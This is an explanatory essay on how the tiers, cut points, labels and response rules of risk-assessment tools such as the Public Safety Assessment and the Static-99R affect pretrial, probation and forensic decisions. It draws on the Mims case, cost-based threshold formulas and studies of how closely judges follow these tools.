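# How the category scheme of an AI decision-support system shapes the harm that follows

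## How a score becomes a label and a label becomes an action

A decision-support system is a computer model or checklist that helps an official, clinician or content moderator decide what to do about a case. It usually produces a numerical score for each case. Most institutions sort these scores into tiers, a small set of ordered categories, and give each tier a label such as "high risk" or "urgent". A cut point is the score at which a case moves from one tier to the next. The categories, cut points and labels together form the category scheme. A response rule then ties each category to an action, such as detention or a maximum waiting time.

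The category scheme can cause or prevent harm independently of how well the model predicts. Two agencies could run the same model on the same people and do very different amounts of harm because one set a lower cutoff score, or responded to the same label with jail instead of a phone call.

### One arrest in San Francisco

On July 4, 2017, San Francisco police arrested Lamonte Mims, a 19-year-old on probation for a felony, on a gun charge. The city's court had used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) since May 2016. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, built the tool from the records of 750,000 cases. According to *Validation of the PSA in San Francisco* (Skog and Lacoe, 2021), the PSA uses nine facts about a person's age, charges and record. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for the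 risk of an arrest for violence.

A nonprofit that works for the sheriff, the San Francisco Pretrial Diversion Project, fills in the form. Mims's form left out a jail term of about three months. ABC7 News reported that Mims answered "no" to the question about earlier sentences, but the head of the nonprofit blamed a staff member who had miscounted his days in jail, according to WGBH's *Did a Bail Reform Algorithm Contribute to This San Francisco Man's Murder?* (2017). Mims was rated a medium risk to public safety and a medium risk of not returning to court, SFist reported in *Can math determine who'll commit a crime while out on bail* (2017). Under the local rules, this result led to a recommendation of release with "assertive case management", which meant reporting four times a week. Judge Sharon Reardon followed the recommendation on July 11. Five days later Mims and a companion, Fantasy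 Decuir, killed Edward French, a 71-year-old photographer. A judge sentenced them both to life in prison, the San Francisco District Attorney's Office announced in *Fantasy Decuir and Lamonte Mims Sentenced to Life* (2024).

The district attorney's office said at the time that the recommendation would have been to hold Mims if the form had included his jail term. *When Government Rules by Software, Citizens Are Left in the Dark*, a Wired article republished by the research institute TRAILS, reported that statement. The jail term counts toward only one of the PSA's results, the score for new arrests. So one wrong answer changed that score, which moved Mims to a different square of a grid, and that square called for a different action. The judge also had Mims's criminal record to consult, at least in theory, and could have rejected the recommendation.

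This case does not show that such schemes mostly err toward leniency. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that a judge's mistakes come to light only after a lenient decision. When a defendant is jailed, nobody can observe whether they would have come to court and stayed out of trouble.

The same chain runs through most systems of this kind, with different people in charge of each link.

| Link | Who usually sets it | What can go wrong |
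|---|---|---|
| Input | The police officer, clerk or nurse who records the facts | A fact is missing or inflated |
| Score | The developer, who picks the factors and their weights | The same score means more danger here than where the developer built the tool |
| Cut points and labels | The developer or the agency | The line sits in the wrong place, or the name suggests more than the score supports |
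| Response rule | The agency, sometimes a legislature | The action is heavier or lighter than the cut point allows for |
| Human decision | The judge, clinician or moderator | The decider follows a wrong label or ignores a right one |
| Outcome | Nobody sets it, but the agency chooses what to record | The harm of overreacting leaves no trace |

An error at one step often causes harm at another. *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool* (Lum, Boudin and Price, 2020) studied 1,916 assessments from San Francisco's pilot year. Police name the charges when they bring someone to jail, with very little oversight, and the PSA report goes to the judge before prosecutors have reviewed those charges. The researchers reran the tool's rules using only the charges that later ended in a conviction, and found that the other charges had raised the recommended level of supervision in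 about 27 percent of cases.

Those charges affect the recommendation mainly through the response rules and have no effect on the two six-point scores. A booking for robbery, for example, led to "Release Not Recommended" whatever the scores were, and a booking for arson moved the recommendation up one level. Even a perfect forecast of new arrests would not have stopped charges from changing the recommendation in this way. The 27 percent is a rough figure, as Lum and colleagues accept. Some people whose charges did not lead to a conviction had committed the offense, while other people pleaded guilty to weak charges because they were in jail.

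San Francisco has since rewritten those rules more than once. In September 2017, two months after French's death, it expanded the list of charges that block a release recommendation to include possessing a firearm while legally barred from having one. This changed the likely recommendation for people arrested in circumstances like Mims's, but it didn't change anyone's score.

### Prediction and recommendation

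The PSA's scores predict what will happen, and they follow the same formula in every court that uses the tool. A local grid then converts the scores into recommended actions. In San Francisco, the courts, the sheriff and the district attorney wrote the grid together. Skog and Lacoe write that such policies "are not empirically based" but reflect how much risk a place will tolerate. For example, they write, one jurisdiction might refuse to recommend release for anyone with more than a 45 percent chance of arrest, while another might release people with a 45 to 50 percent chance under close supervision.

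Even the range of possible actions is a local choice. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR) helps courts adopt the PSA. Its *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* tells local teams to fill in every box of the grid themselves. APPR's current template has no box for detention, on the ground that the law decides who is eligible for detention. At the time of the 2021 validation, San Francisco still used the older grid, which included "Release Not Recommended". The same pair of scores could therefore lead to advice against release in San Francisco and a level of supervision elsewhere.

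McKay sets out four arrangements that the economist Alex Albright distinguishes: people decide without an algorithm, they receive a prediction, they receive a prediction with a recommendation, or the rule decides by itself. In the last of these the response rule is binding. In the third it is advisory, and the decider may override it, that is, depart from what it recommends. (In Kentucky the legislature supplied the recommendation, for risk tiers that judges already saw.)

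Advisory rules vary a good deal in how much they bind in practice, so knowing that a rule is advisory doesn't help much in predicting what will happen to people. Eric Siddall, a Los Angeles prosecutor, told WGBH that judges would find it very hard to go against a tool "couched in science". Judges in San Francisco mostly did follow the grid. They released 70 percent of the people whom it marked for release by the first court hearing, and held 73 percent of those it did not. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a different pattern in a randomized trial in four Utah counties. In 18 percent of the cases where judges saw the PSA, the recommendation was release without cash bail and the judge accepted it. In another 46 percent, the recommendation was the same but the judge imposed cash bail. Judges thus overrode about seven in ten recommendations of release without cash bail.

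### Where the cut point belongs

A model's raw output is often a probability, and someone has to decide whether 20 percent or 45 percent counts as "high". Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, call this a normative choice that data alone cannot settle. Decision theory can at least show which values the choice depends on. The standard treatment is Elkan's (2001) *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*.

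Let *p* be the probability that a person will cause or suffer some harm if nobody acts. Let *C* be the cost of acting on someone who would have caused or suffered no harm, and *D* the cost of failing to act on someone who would. Acting then costs (1 − *p*)*C* on average, since it is a mistake only in the harmless cases. Leaving the person alone costs *pD*. Acting is the cheaper course when

(1 − *p*)*C* < *pD*, which is the same as *p* > *C*/(*C* + *D*).

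The right-hand side is the cut point. It depends only on how bad a missed harm is relative to a needless intervention, so an agency need not put a dollar figure on either. It needs to decide how many needless interventions it would accept to avoid one missed harm. The formula also works in reverse, as doctors use it in *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral*. Acting at a threshold *p* treats one missed harm as equal to (1 − *p*)/*p* needless interventions, so an agency that picks a cut point also picks a ratio, even if it never discussed one.

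Suppose an agency sets *C* at 1 and *D* at 4. Its cut point is 1/5, or 20 percent, and everyone above that gets the label "high risk" and a weekly phone call. The agency then keeps the label but replaces the phone call with an ankle monitor, which raises *C*, the loss from imposing the response on a harmless person, to 3. The cut point should now be 3/7, or about 43 percent. For someone at 30 percent, the expected loss from acting has risen from 0.7 to 2.1, while the expected loss from leaving the person alone is still 1.2. By its own valuation, the agency is now wrong to monitor people between 20 and 43 percent, but the model has not changed and no test of its accuracy would reveal the error.

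The derivation of the original cut point assumed that phone calls prevent all the harm, so it left out any harm that happens despite a call. That assumption is false if ankle monitors work better than phone calls, as the agency might argue. If phone calls prevented only half the harm, the same reasoning would put the original cut point at 1/(1 + 2), or 33 percent.

Imai and colleagues divide defendants into four types according to whether they would be rearrested with and without cash bail. "Safe" defendants would not be rearrested either way, and "hopeless" defendants would be rearrested either way. "Preventable" defendants would be rearrested only without bail, and "backlash" defendants only with it. An ordinary risk score estimates what happens without intervention, so it groups preventable defendants with hopeless ones and safe defendants with backlash ones. The formula is sound only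 if nearly everyone who would do harm is preventable and hardly anyone is a backlash case.

A response that prevents no harm cannot be justified at any cut point, and it is doubtful whether some common responses prevent any. The research summary in the APPR guide cites two studies in which supervision either made no improvement in low-risk defendants' chances of succeeding before trial or reduced them. It finds no adequate study in which cash bail improved public safety. APPR campaigns for alternatives to cash bail, which is a reason to read its summary with some care.

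*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) counts the harm of detention for everyone in jail, including those who would have committed a violent crime. If detention does 1 unit of harm and the crime does 4, the paper's rule is to detain anyone whose probability of committing a violent crime is above 1/4, where the formula above appeared to give 1/5. The two rules agree once the harm that the response does even when it is warranted is subtracted from *D* (here 4 − 1 = 3). In their simple form, both rules also give every violent crime the same weight and every detention the same weight, so a week in jail counts the same for a person who will lose a job over it as for one who has no job to lose.

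The formula also needs calibrated probabilities. If a model is calibrated, about 10 percent of the people to whom it gives a 10 percent chance of arrest will be arrested. The PSA produces a score rather than a probability, so officials who build a grid have to attach a probability to each score. The APPR guide suggests starting from the national figures because the local ones are at first unknown. In the national figures, 90 percent of people with a score of 1 for new arrests stayed free of arrest, but Skog and Lacoe found that only 67 percent did in San Francisco. People in San Francisco with a score of 3 were as likely to be arrested as people with a score of 6 in the national data.

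With a cut point of 50 percent, only a score of 6 is above the line on the national figures, which covers 7 percent of the released people in the San Francisco study. On the local figures, every score from 3 up is above it, which covers 68 percent of them. The gap is far too wide to ignore, although part of it may come from differences in how the studies counted arrests, and the local study could observe only people who were released before their cases closed.

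A score can also be calibrated across some groups but not others. Skog and Lacoe found that the score for new arrests in San Francisco was calibrated across racial and ethnic groups but not between men and women. A single cut point on that scale therefore corresponds to a different probability of new arrest for men than for women.

Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) observe in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that, for a single decision, it is enough for a model to place each person on the correct side of the cut point. Good calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. A model that gave every patient the average risk would be perfectly calibrated but could not help anyone choose between them.

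### What a line does to the people near it

When the cutoff is 20 percent, people at 19 and 21 percent get different treatment, though hardly any model is precise enough to tell them apart, while people at 21 and 60 percent get the same treatment. Every set of tiers has both effects, wherever its cutoffs lie.

People whose scores fall close to the line are marginal cases. A mistake about them matters little to the agency. With *C* at 1 and *D* at 4, the average loss for someone at 21 percent is 0.79 if the agency acts and 0.84 if it doesn't. At 60 percent, the figures are 0.40 and 2.40. Both people are labeled "high risk", so the label doesn't show that one decision was close. Any coarsening, or replacement of a detailed score with broader categories, loses information in this way. The decision can still matter a great deal to the person, who may go home on one side of the line and to jail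 on the other. Marginal cases are also the ones in which a small error on a form can most easily change the label.

One remedy is to send cases near the threshold for careful review instead of forcing a choice. Suppose review always gets the answer right and carries a loss of 0.2, a fifth of the loss from a needless intervention. Review then has a lower expected loss than leaving someone alone when 4*p* exceeds 0.2, so when *p* is above 5 percent. It has a lower expected loss than acting when 1 − *p* exceeds 0.2, so when *p* is below 80 percent. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) arrives at the same thresholds for patients at risk of heart failure. The range between them is very wide, but it would shrink quickly if review carried a greater loss or reviewers made mistakes.

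Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, get a much narrower review band by asking for review only where the evidence is weak. Their system predicts whether a donated kidney will be accepted within the first 100 offers on the waiting list. If not, the hospital system should consider offering it out of turn before it spoils. They count a needless departure from the list as half as bad as a possible wasted kidney, which puts the cutoff at a two-thirds chance of acceptance. A model may decide a case only when its entire 99 percent confidence interval is on one side of that cutoff. The system sent 6.5 percent of the test kidneys for further review, which in the study was done by a more complex model rather than a doctor.

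With more than two tiers, each boundary needs its own estimate of the harm from each of the two possible errors. Emergency medicine calls these errors under-triage, which places a patient in a less urgent category than the condition warrants, and over-triage, which places the patient in a more urgent one. Under-triage harms the patient who waits too long. Over-triage in a crowded department makes somebody else wait longer, though it can look harmless by comparison.

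Not all labels rest on a probability. Two English police forces have been building a tool for domestic abuse cases. *Hampshire and Thames Valley Police DARAT*, a description of the tool on the British government's website, defines its tiers by the kind of offense the model forecasts. "High risk" means a domestic offense of a type on a list of serious offenses, and "medium risk" means any other domestic offense. An officer who took "high" to mean "very likely" would misread the label, since a near-certain minor offense belongs in the medium tier.

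An institution that must act has to set a threshold, but people disagree about who should set it and what the decision-maker should see. Some practitioners favor standard tiers with set responses because they make officials treat similar cases alike and guarantee serious cases a minimum of attention. Critics of labels want the system to report the probability itself, so that the decision-maker can tell a close call from a clear one. Others would keep the categories but choose cut points by how much they improve the final decision, which depends on the model, the response and the person deciding. A fourth group regards the category scheme as public policy, for which officials should be publicly accountable as they would be for any other rule.

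## The case for standard tiers with set responses

Supporters of standard tiers argue first that officials treat similar people very differently. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) compared judges who received recommendations from a risk tool. Fifteen percent of the judges followed release recommendations less than 40 percent of the time, while 22 percent followed them more than 70 percent of the time. A defendant's release therefore depended partly on which judge was assigned the case. Judges who most often followed the tool released more than three times as many people as those who least often followed it, yet the defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate. Racial disparities in detention also shrank as judges followed the tool more often.

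The study covers 2017 through 2019 in Pittsburgh's municipal court, where judges received cases at random. APPR's *Pretrial Research Highlights in 2024* credits this design with isolating the effect of following the tool. That slightly overstates what the design can show, because random assignment makes each judge's defendants comparable but doesn't make the judges comparable. A judge who follows the tool may also dislike cash bail for reasons unrelated to the tool, and a reluctant judge ordered to follow it might behave differently.

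Set responses support equal treatment even when the tool's predictions are mediocre, because everyone with a given record starts from the same response. The Bureau of Justice Assistance, part of the US Justice Department, recommends decision grids partly because every square has a clear preferred outcome.

Set responses also help an agency ration its resources. APPR advises courts to send everyone reminders of court dates, which can raise appearance rates by roughly 30 to 50 percent, and to save supervision for the people most likely to fail. Spain's VioGén system rations police protection for women who report partner violence in a similar way. Once a rule specifies the usual response, anyone can also count the departures from it. In *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, the Data Collaborative for Justice drew on 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023 and found that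 the city's tool recommended release without conditions in 88 percent of cases. When the tool recommended this in felony cases, judges followed the recommendation only about half the time for nonviolent charges and less than a third of the time for violent ones, according to Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025). These figures measure how often judges departed from the tool's recommendations, but they can't be used to determine whether the judges or the tool were right.

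### From nine facts to a release level

Imai and colleagues report that dozens of American jurisdictions use the PSA. Court staff use official records to answer questions about nine facts, and software adds up the points. APPR's *The Public Safety Assessment* (2021) forbids scoring by hand, to avoid human error, though software can't catch a wrong answer like the one on Lamonte Mims's form.

Dana is an invented defendant, aged 27 and under arrest for shoplifting. She has another charge pending, one misdemeanor conviction and one missed court date from last year. The points below come from APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). A dash means the fact doesn't count toward that result.

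| Fact | Dana | Missed court | New arrest | Violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 27 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Current charge is violent | No | – | – | 0 |
| Another charge pending | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Misdemeanor conviction | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Felony conviction | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Violent conviction | No | – | 0 | 0 |
| Missed court in past two years | Once | 2 | 1 | – |
| Missed court before that | No | 0 | – | – |
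| Past sentence to incarceration | No | – | 0 | – |
| **Total points** | | **4 of 7** | **5 of 13** | **2 of 7** |
| **Result** | | **4 on a scale of 1 to 6** | **4 on a scale of 1 to 6** | **No flag** |

Converting the totals to six-point scales already loses detail. For new arrests, for example, a total of five or six points becomes a 4, and any total from nine to thirteen becomes a 6. The violence flag appears at four points.

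Each jurisdiction then sets release levels in a grid that APPR calls a Release Conditions Matrix. One axis is the score for missing court, the other is the score for new arrests, and each square holds a release level. Montana courts' *Montana Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix* (2026) has three levels. Some squares are blank because the point tables rule out those pairs of scores. For example, nobody can get a 6 for missing court and a 1 for new arrests, since the same missed dates and convictions count toward both.

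Dana's two scores of 4 put her in Release Level 2. She must come to court, obey the law, stay in touch with her lawyer and get permission before leaving the state. She gets court reminders and checks in with a case manager at least once a month, by phone, by video or in person. The judge may add conditions such as drug testing. The grid also shows local outcomes for each score. In cases that closed from 2023 through 2025, 70 percent of people with her score for missing court had no warrant for a missed date, and 62 percent of people with her score for new arrests had no new arrest.

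Without the pending charge, which prosecutors may later drop, Dana would still have a 4 for missing court, but her score for new arrests would fall to 2. That would put her in Level 1, with no check-ins.

Other places treat the same pair of scores differently, so equal treatment holds only within a county or state. In California, the Calaveras County Superior Court and Probation Department's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* puts the pair in the lowest level. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* puts it in the fourth of five levels, with two meetings and two phone calls a month.

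Suppose Dana's arrest had been for assault. Her scores on the six-point scales would stay the same, but her violence points would double to four and trigger the flag. In New Orleans the flag raises a defendant by one level, which would take Dana to the top level and a detention hearing. In Montana it lets the judge depart from the grid and require money for release. In the data behind the PSA, 4 to 11 percent of flagged people were arrested for a violent offense before trial, compared with 1 to 3 percent of the others, so the flag does not mean that violence is likely.

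APPR now discourages several of these features. Its *Responsible Use of the PSA* urges courts to drop automatic increases based on the charge and any recommendation of detention or cash bail. It also advises against coloring squares red or orange, since most people in them succeed. An older type of framework survives in some places and in the research. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), for example, analyzes the Dane County trial, which used a fixed formula for choosing between cash bail and a signed promise. Montana's current matrix still raises a defendant accused of assaulting a partner or relative to at least Level 2, and allows cash conditions in Level 3.

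### A common vocabulary for corrections

A second argument for standard tiers is that they give agencies a common language. Two probation offices can both call someone "high risk" and mean different things, because their tools use different scales. In 2017 Karl Hanson and colleagues proposed five standard risk levels through the Justice Center of the Council of State Governments. They defined each level by expected reoffending and the kind of person it describes, so that agencies could then work out which scores on their own tools belong in it. *Improving Our Risk Communication* describes the aim as giving familiar risk labels "non-arbitrary anchors".

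The State of Minnesota's *Evidence-Based 5-Level Framework for Probation Supervision* (2026) ties a minimum amount of contact to each level.

| Level | Who belongs in it | Reoffending within two years, without intervention | Minimum contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | People much like those with no criminal record | Below 5% (average 3%) | Minimal, can be automated |
| II | People with a few mild problems and below-average risk | 5–29% (average 19%) | Every three months |
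| III | People in the middle of the range, with several problems | 30–49% (average 40%) | Monthly |
| IV | People with long involvement in crime and some chronic problems | 50–84% (average 65%) | Twice a month |
| V | People with entrenched problems in most areas of life | 85% or more (average 90%) | Weekly |

The levels are also meant to indicate a prognosis. Most people in Level II are expected to move down to Level I after intervention, while those in Level V are expected to remain at well above average risk even if treatment helps. Knowing a person's level should therefore give an official some idea of what to do and what to expect. However, the levels are broad. Two people in Level IV can differ by more than 30 percentage points in their likelihood of reoffending, and Level V, described as "virtually certain to reoffend", includes people with a 15 percent chance of not reoffending.

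Critics doubt that the same level means the same thing on every tool. *Consistency and Construct Validity of the Five-Level System for Risk Communication* raises this objection before testing the levels on two tools for men convicted of sexual offenses. Researchers had mostly checked whether reoffending rates matched, although the levels are also meant to describe a psychological profile. A tool that counts only past events and one that also measures treatable problems could put two men with the same statistical risk in the same level, and the shared label would hide the fact that only the second tool gives a therapist much useful information.

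The tests so far partly support the five levels. When *Improving Our Risk Communication* applied them to a short checklist for general reoffending, the scores matched four of the levels reasonably well, but no score reached Level V. People in Levels II to IV mostly had the expected profiles, but people in Level I did not.

In a version for sexual offenses, the same labels cover an even wider range of risk. Level III corresponds to 5 to 8 percent recidivism over five years in the table that *Enhancing Rehabilitation Practices* reproduces, but to 40 percent over two years in Minnesota's table. An official who moves between the two would recognize the level and could badly misjudge the danger. The levels are still useful within a single program. The same paper used them to look for patients in a German clinic who got too much or too little treatment for their risk.

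### How much of the score reaches the decision

Supporters also say that tiers bring statistical evidence into court decisions. How much that evidence affects a decision depends on what else goes into the grid. Lowder, Kamara and Kent (2023), in *Pretrial Decision-Making Matrices*, compared how the grids of 29 Indiana counties combined results from the same risk tool with the current charge. The grids differed in layout and in the kinds of release they offered, but overall they gave more weight to the charge than to the risk assessment. Allowing for how often judges typically follow such grids, they concluded that the tool probably explains between 20 and 36 percent of the variation in decisions.

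A grid can shrink a tool's influence. Suppose a county rates each defendant's risk and charge from 1 to 3, then adds the two ratings with the charge counted twice. If the ratings are unrelated and equally spread out, the charge contributes four times as much variance as risk, because doubling a number quadruples its variance. Risk then accounts for one fifth of the variance in the result, even if every judge follows the grid.

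The Indiana range is projected from the grids and typical adherence rates; Lowder and colleagues did not measure it in actual decisions. It also doesn't apply to Montana, where the grid uses only the scores and the charge matters only through exceptions. But it weakens the claim that a validated tool makes the tiers evidence-based, because a defendant's place in these Indiana grids depended more on the charge than on the tool's score.

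A county may have reason to set a lower cut point for people facing serious charges, because a new offense by them could do more harm. APPR rejects the other common reason, that people facing more serious charges are more likely to miss court or be arrested again, and says no reliable research supports it.

### What judges do with the matrix

Judges can weaken the link further. *Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix* (Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues, *Federal Probation*, 2024) analyzed 8,486 cases from 2017 and 2018 in a large southeastern county that had recently adopted the PSA. Judges' decisions to release or detain matched the recommendations of pretrial staff in 53 percent of cases.

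That figure is weaker evidence about the matrix than it seems, because the study mostly measured whether judges agreed with staff advice that the matrix didn't contain. The matrix had no square for detention, but staff recommended detention for 78 percent of defendants, including just over half of those with the lowest score for new arrests. Judges detained 39 percent. They released 3,635 people whom staff wanted to hold, and held 352 whom staff wanted to release.

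Among the 1,575 released defendants whose cases had closed, 17 percent of those released against staff advice were arrested again, compared with 7 percent of those released in line with it. Once the researchers accounted for scores and personal characteristics, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Other studies also find frequent departures, but often toward harsher decisions. Torres, Vaughn and Williams (2025), in *Detention or Dissent*, observed 330 detention hearings in one New Jersey courtroom. Most defendants were jailed or put under the strictest monitoring, even in lower-risk cases. These hearings happen only when a prosecutor asks for detention, so they are a poor guide to ordinary cases. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large courts, suggests that agreement with a score can also be misleading. Judges cited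 scores selectively to justify punitive conditions, so an auditor who counted only departures would record some of those decisions as successes.

The evidence is mixed. In a study that APPR cites, judges usually decided in line with a matrix, and defendants did better in places that used one. In an earlier survey that Bechtel and colleagues review, 80 percent of judges said the PSA "always" or "often" informed their release decisions, while a third considered the loss of discretion a weakness.

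APPR replies that local values and judicial discretion are part of the design. Judges, prosecutors, defense lawyers, victim advocates and others fill in the grid together, and its levels are "presumptive", meaning they apply unless there is further information. A judge may learn that a defendant has a steady job or that a witness is frightened, and neither fact is among the nine, so on this view a judge who departs from the grid may be using the system as intended.

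This is a good answer to the complaint that grids are crude, but it makes departures much harder to interpret. Unless judges record their reasons, nobody can tell whether they are responding to new facts or habitually ignoring the grid. APPR itself tells local teams to limit exceptions, because too many would produce inconsistent decisions. Kentucky's experience supports the warning. According to a 2018 study that APPR summarizes, release without cash bail rose by 13 percent right after the state began basing decisions on risk assessment, then fell almost back to its old level. One explanation is that judges overrode the assessment results.

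## The case for reporting probabilities instead of labels

Critics of risk labels want the assessor to report how likely an event is, and the judge or jury to decide whether that is too likely. Scurich (2018), in *The case against categorical risk estimates*, argues against labels in forensic assessment, where clinicians advise courts and hospitals on a person's risk of violence or reoffending. Labels are the usual format there. Judges and practitioners prefer them, and the two most common instruments, the HCR-20 and the Static-99, require them. The HCR-20 is a structured guide to assessing the risk of violence, and the Static-99 is a points scale for men charged with or convicted of a sexual offense.

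The argument is partly empirical. People disagree about how much risk "high risk" means, and sorting a continuous estimate into categories does not improve prediction. The argument is also normative, because to call someone "high risk", an assessor has to weigh the benefit of stopping a person who would have offended against the harm of confining one who would not. Scurich regards this as a value judgment that belongs to the jury and on which science has no authority. People in the field have already denounced flat predictions that a person is or is not dangerous, and Scurich considers a label such as "medium risk" to be the same practice with more categories.

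### What people take "high risk" to mean

The evidence that people disagree about these terms is fairly strong. In *Does Using Nonnumerical Terms to Describe Risk Aid Violence Risk Communication?* (Hilton, Carter and colleagues, 2008), 60 forensic clinicians who answered a questionnaire interpreted the verbal terms differently from one another. Their labels for one group of violent offenders also shifted with the comparison group, so an offender's label could change depending on who else was under review. Adding words to numerical probabilities did not change the clinicians' hypothetical decisions. This result supports Scurich less than it may seem to, because the words, though not useful, did no visible harm when they accompanied a number.

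McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues (2023), in *What's Risk Got to Do With It*, found a much wider spread among people who handle juvenile cases. Their 309 respondents, mostly probation officers, read about a 15-year-old boy after his first arrest, with a risk label that the researchers varied at random. Respondents who read "low risk" put his chance of committing another crime within a year anywhere from 0 to 50 percent. For "high risk" the range was 0 to about 90 percent. The average estimate did rise with the label, from 17 percent for "low" to 37 for "moderate" and 51 for "high", but it was barely higher for "very high". (The researchers excluded another 123 people who could not correctly answer a question about which risk level they had just read.)

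The boy then failed a drug test while on probation, and respondents said how likely they were to send him to a residential facility. The label had no significant direct relationship with their answers, but their own estimates of his risk did. Each additional percentage point of estimated risk was associated with a 0.19-point increase in willingness to send him there. At that rate, an official who took "low risk" to mean 0 percent and one who took it to mean 50 percent would differ by nearly 10 points, almost as much as the average willingness across all respondents, which was 10.5 percent. Part of this association may run the other way, since officials who favor confinement may also expect more crime.

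Some officials also think their reports give probabilities when they do not. Thirty-three respondents said local reports gave a percentage chance of reoffending, but 18 of them worked in states whose tools do not provide one.

Better words might narrow the disagreement, but experience with other scales is discouraging. A US Defense Department safety standard uses five words for probability. In *Selecting Appropriate Words for Naming the Rows and Columns*, survey respondents placed "frequent" at 72 on a 100-point line, "probable" at 68, "occasional" at 40, "remote" at 20 and "improbable" at 18, so the five words conveyed about three levels.

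### What a label throws away

Even a label that everyone understood would discard detail. Izumo (2025), in *Quantifying Information Loss under Coarse-Grained Partitions*, proposes a way to measure the loss. Imagine someone who knows how many people are in each tier but has never seen their scores. With nothing else to go on, this person assumes that the people in a tier are spread evenly over its possible scores. The loss is the distance between that guess and the real spread, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions:

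*D* = Σ *P*(*u*) ln[*P*(*u*)/*Q*(*u*)]

Here *P*(*u*) is the real share of people with score *u*, and *Q*(*u*) is the guessed share, which is the tier's total share divided by the number of scores in it. The loss is the sum, over all scores, of the real share multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of the real share to the guessed share. Izumo proves that the loss is zero only when people are spread evenly within every tier, which rarely happens.

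Helmus, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Static-99R & Static-2002R Evaluators' Workbook*, label every score of 6 or more on the Static-99R, the revised Static-99, "well above average risk," the top tier. This example leaves out scores of 10 and above because they are so rare. The rates below are predicted rates of a new charge or conviction for a sexual offense.

| Score | Rate within five years | Real share of the tier | Guessed share | Contribution to the loss |
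|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.6% | 47% | 25% | 0.297 |
| 7 | 23.7% | 33% | 25% | 0.092 |
| 8 | 31.0% | 16% | 25% | −0.071 |
| 9 | 39.5% | 4% | 25% | −0.073 |
| **Total** | | **100%** | **100%** | **about 0.24** |

Splitting the tier into scores 6–7 and 8–9 would cut the loss to about 0.05. A court could do little with either loss figure, but the mistaken guess also distorts the expected reoffending rate. Someone who assumes the scores are evenly spread would expect 28 percent of the men in this tier to reoffend within five years, while the real mix of scores gives 23 percent.

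The measure is of limited use to critics of labels because it captures how much labels distort the description of the whole group, while a judge has to decide about one person. If exactly a quarter of the men had each score, the loss would be zero, but a judge who saw only the label still could not tell a man at 17.6 percent from a man at 39.5 percent.

The cut point that loses the least information is not necessarily the right one. In Izumo's example of ten students with test scores from 0 to 10, a pass mark of 7 loses the least information, but only one student reaches it. If students with a 6 can follow the next course, the pass mark should be 6. Izumo accepts that when a category leads to an action, the consequences of errors may matter more than how closely the categories reflect the scores. Supporters of decision-based cut points also argue that fewer categories can sometimes produce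 better decisions.

### Whose judgment the label expresses

Scurich's normative argument rests on the fact that an assessor who chooses the cut point for "high risk" also sets a ratio between missed harms and needless confinements. The court never hears that ratio, so nobody can cross-examine the assessor about it.

This is a good objection to letting the assessor choose the cutoff, but a weaker one to having a cutoff at all. Virginia's law on sexually violent predators names the instrument that assessors must use and sets the score a person must reach before commitment proceedings can continue, according to Skeem (2011), in *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment*. Legislators made the value judgment there, and voters can see what they chose. With a probability, each judge sets a private cutoff, and the Pittsburgh study of pretrial judges gives some idea of how much those cutoffs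 might differ.

Assessors who assign labels at their own discretion can also make predictions less accurate. *Estimating the Probability of Sexual Recidivism Among Men Charged or Convicted* (Helmus, 2021) describes a study of 441 people who left Minnesota prisons in 2012. Risk levels taken straight from a statistical scale were strongly related to later arrests for sexual offenses. A committee that included the prison warden, a police officer and a treatment professional considered such scales along with other information and assigned its own levels. Those levels had little or no relationship to the arrests. A fixed cut point would have avoided this problem, so the study supports Scurich's distrust of assessors' labels more than the wider case against categories.

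The proposal does not obviously apply to some tools. An assessor using the HCR-20 considers a list of risk factors and then assigns a category without producing a numerical estimate, so courts that wanted a probability would need a different instrument.

### Whether people can use a probability

A common objection to reporting probabilities is that judges and jurors handle them badly. The best evidence for this is an experiment by Jorge Varela and colleagues, summarized in Palo Alto University's *Communication Format Influences Perceptions of Offender Risk*. In it, 211 people who had reported for jury duty read about a man with a Static-99R score of either 1 or 6. Some read that he was in the "low" or "high" risk category. Others read that 9.4 or 31.2 percent of men with his score were arrested for another sexual offense within five years. Only those who saw labels rated the high scorer as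 clearly riskier than the low scorer.

A third format compared the man with a typical sex offender. Among participants who read that his reoffending rate was about three-quarters of the typical one, almost 80 percent said he was *more* likely than other offenders to reoffend. Varela and colleagues suggest that many jurors may struggle with numbers, or may be so sure that sex offenders reoffend that no statistic changes their minds. Across all formats, 95 percent of participants expected a new offense within five years.

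In *Risk assessment communication difficulties*, mock jurors at a simulated hearing decided whether to commit a sexual offender. They voted for commitment more often as his risk rose, but only when the expert described the risk with labels. This is evidence against the simplest version of the proposal, in which an expert states a percentage and leaves the jury to interpret it.

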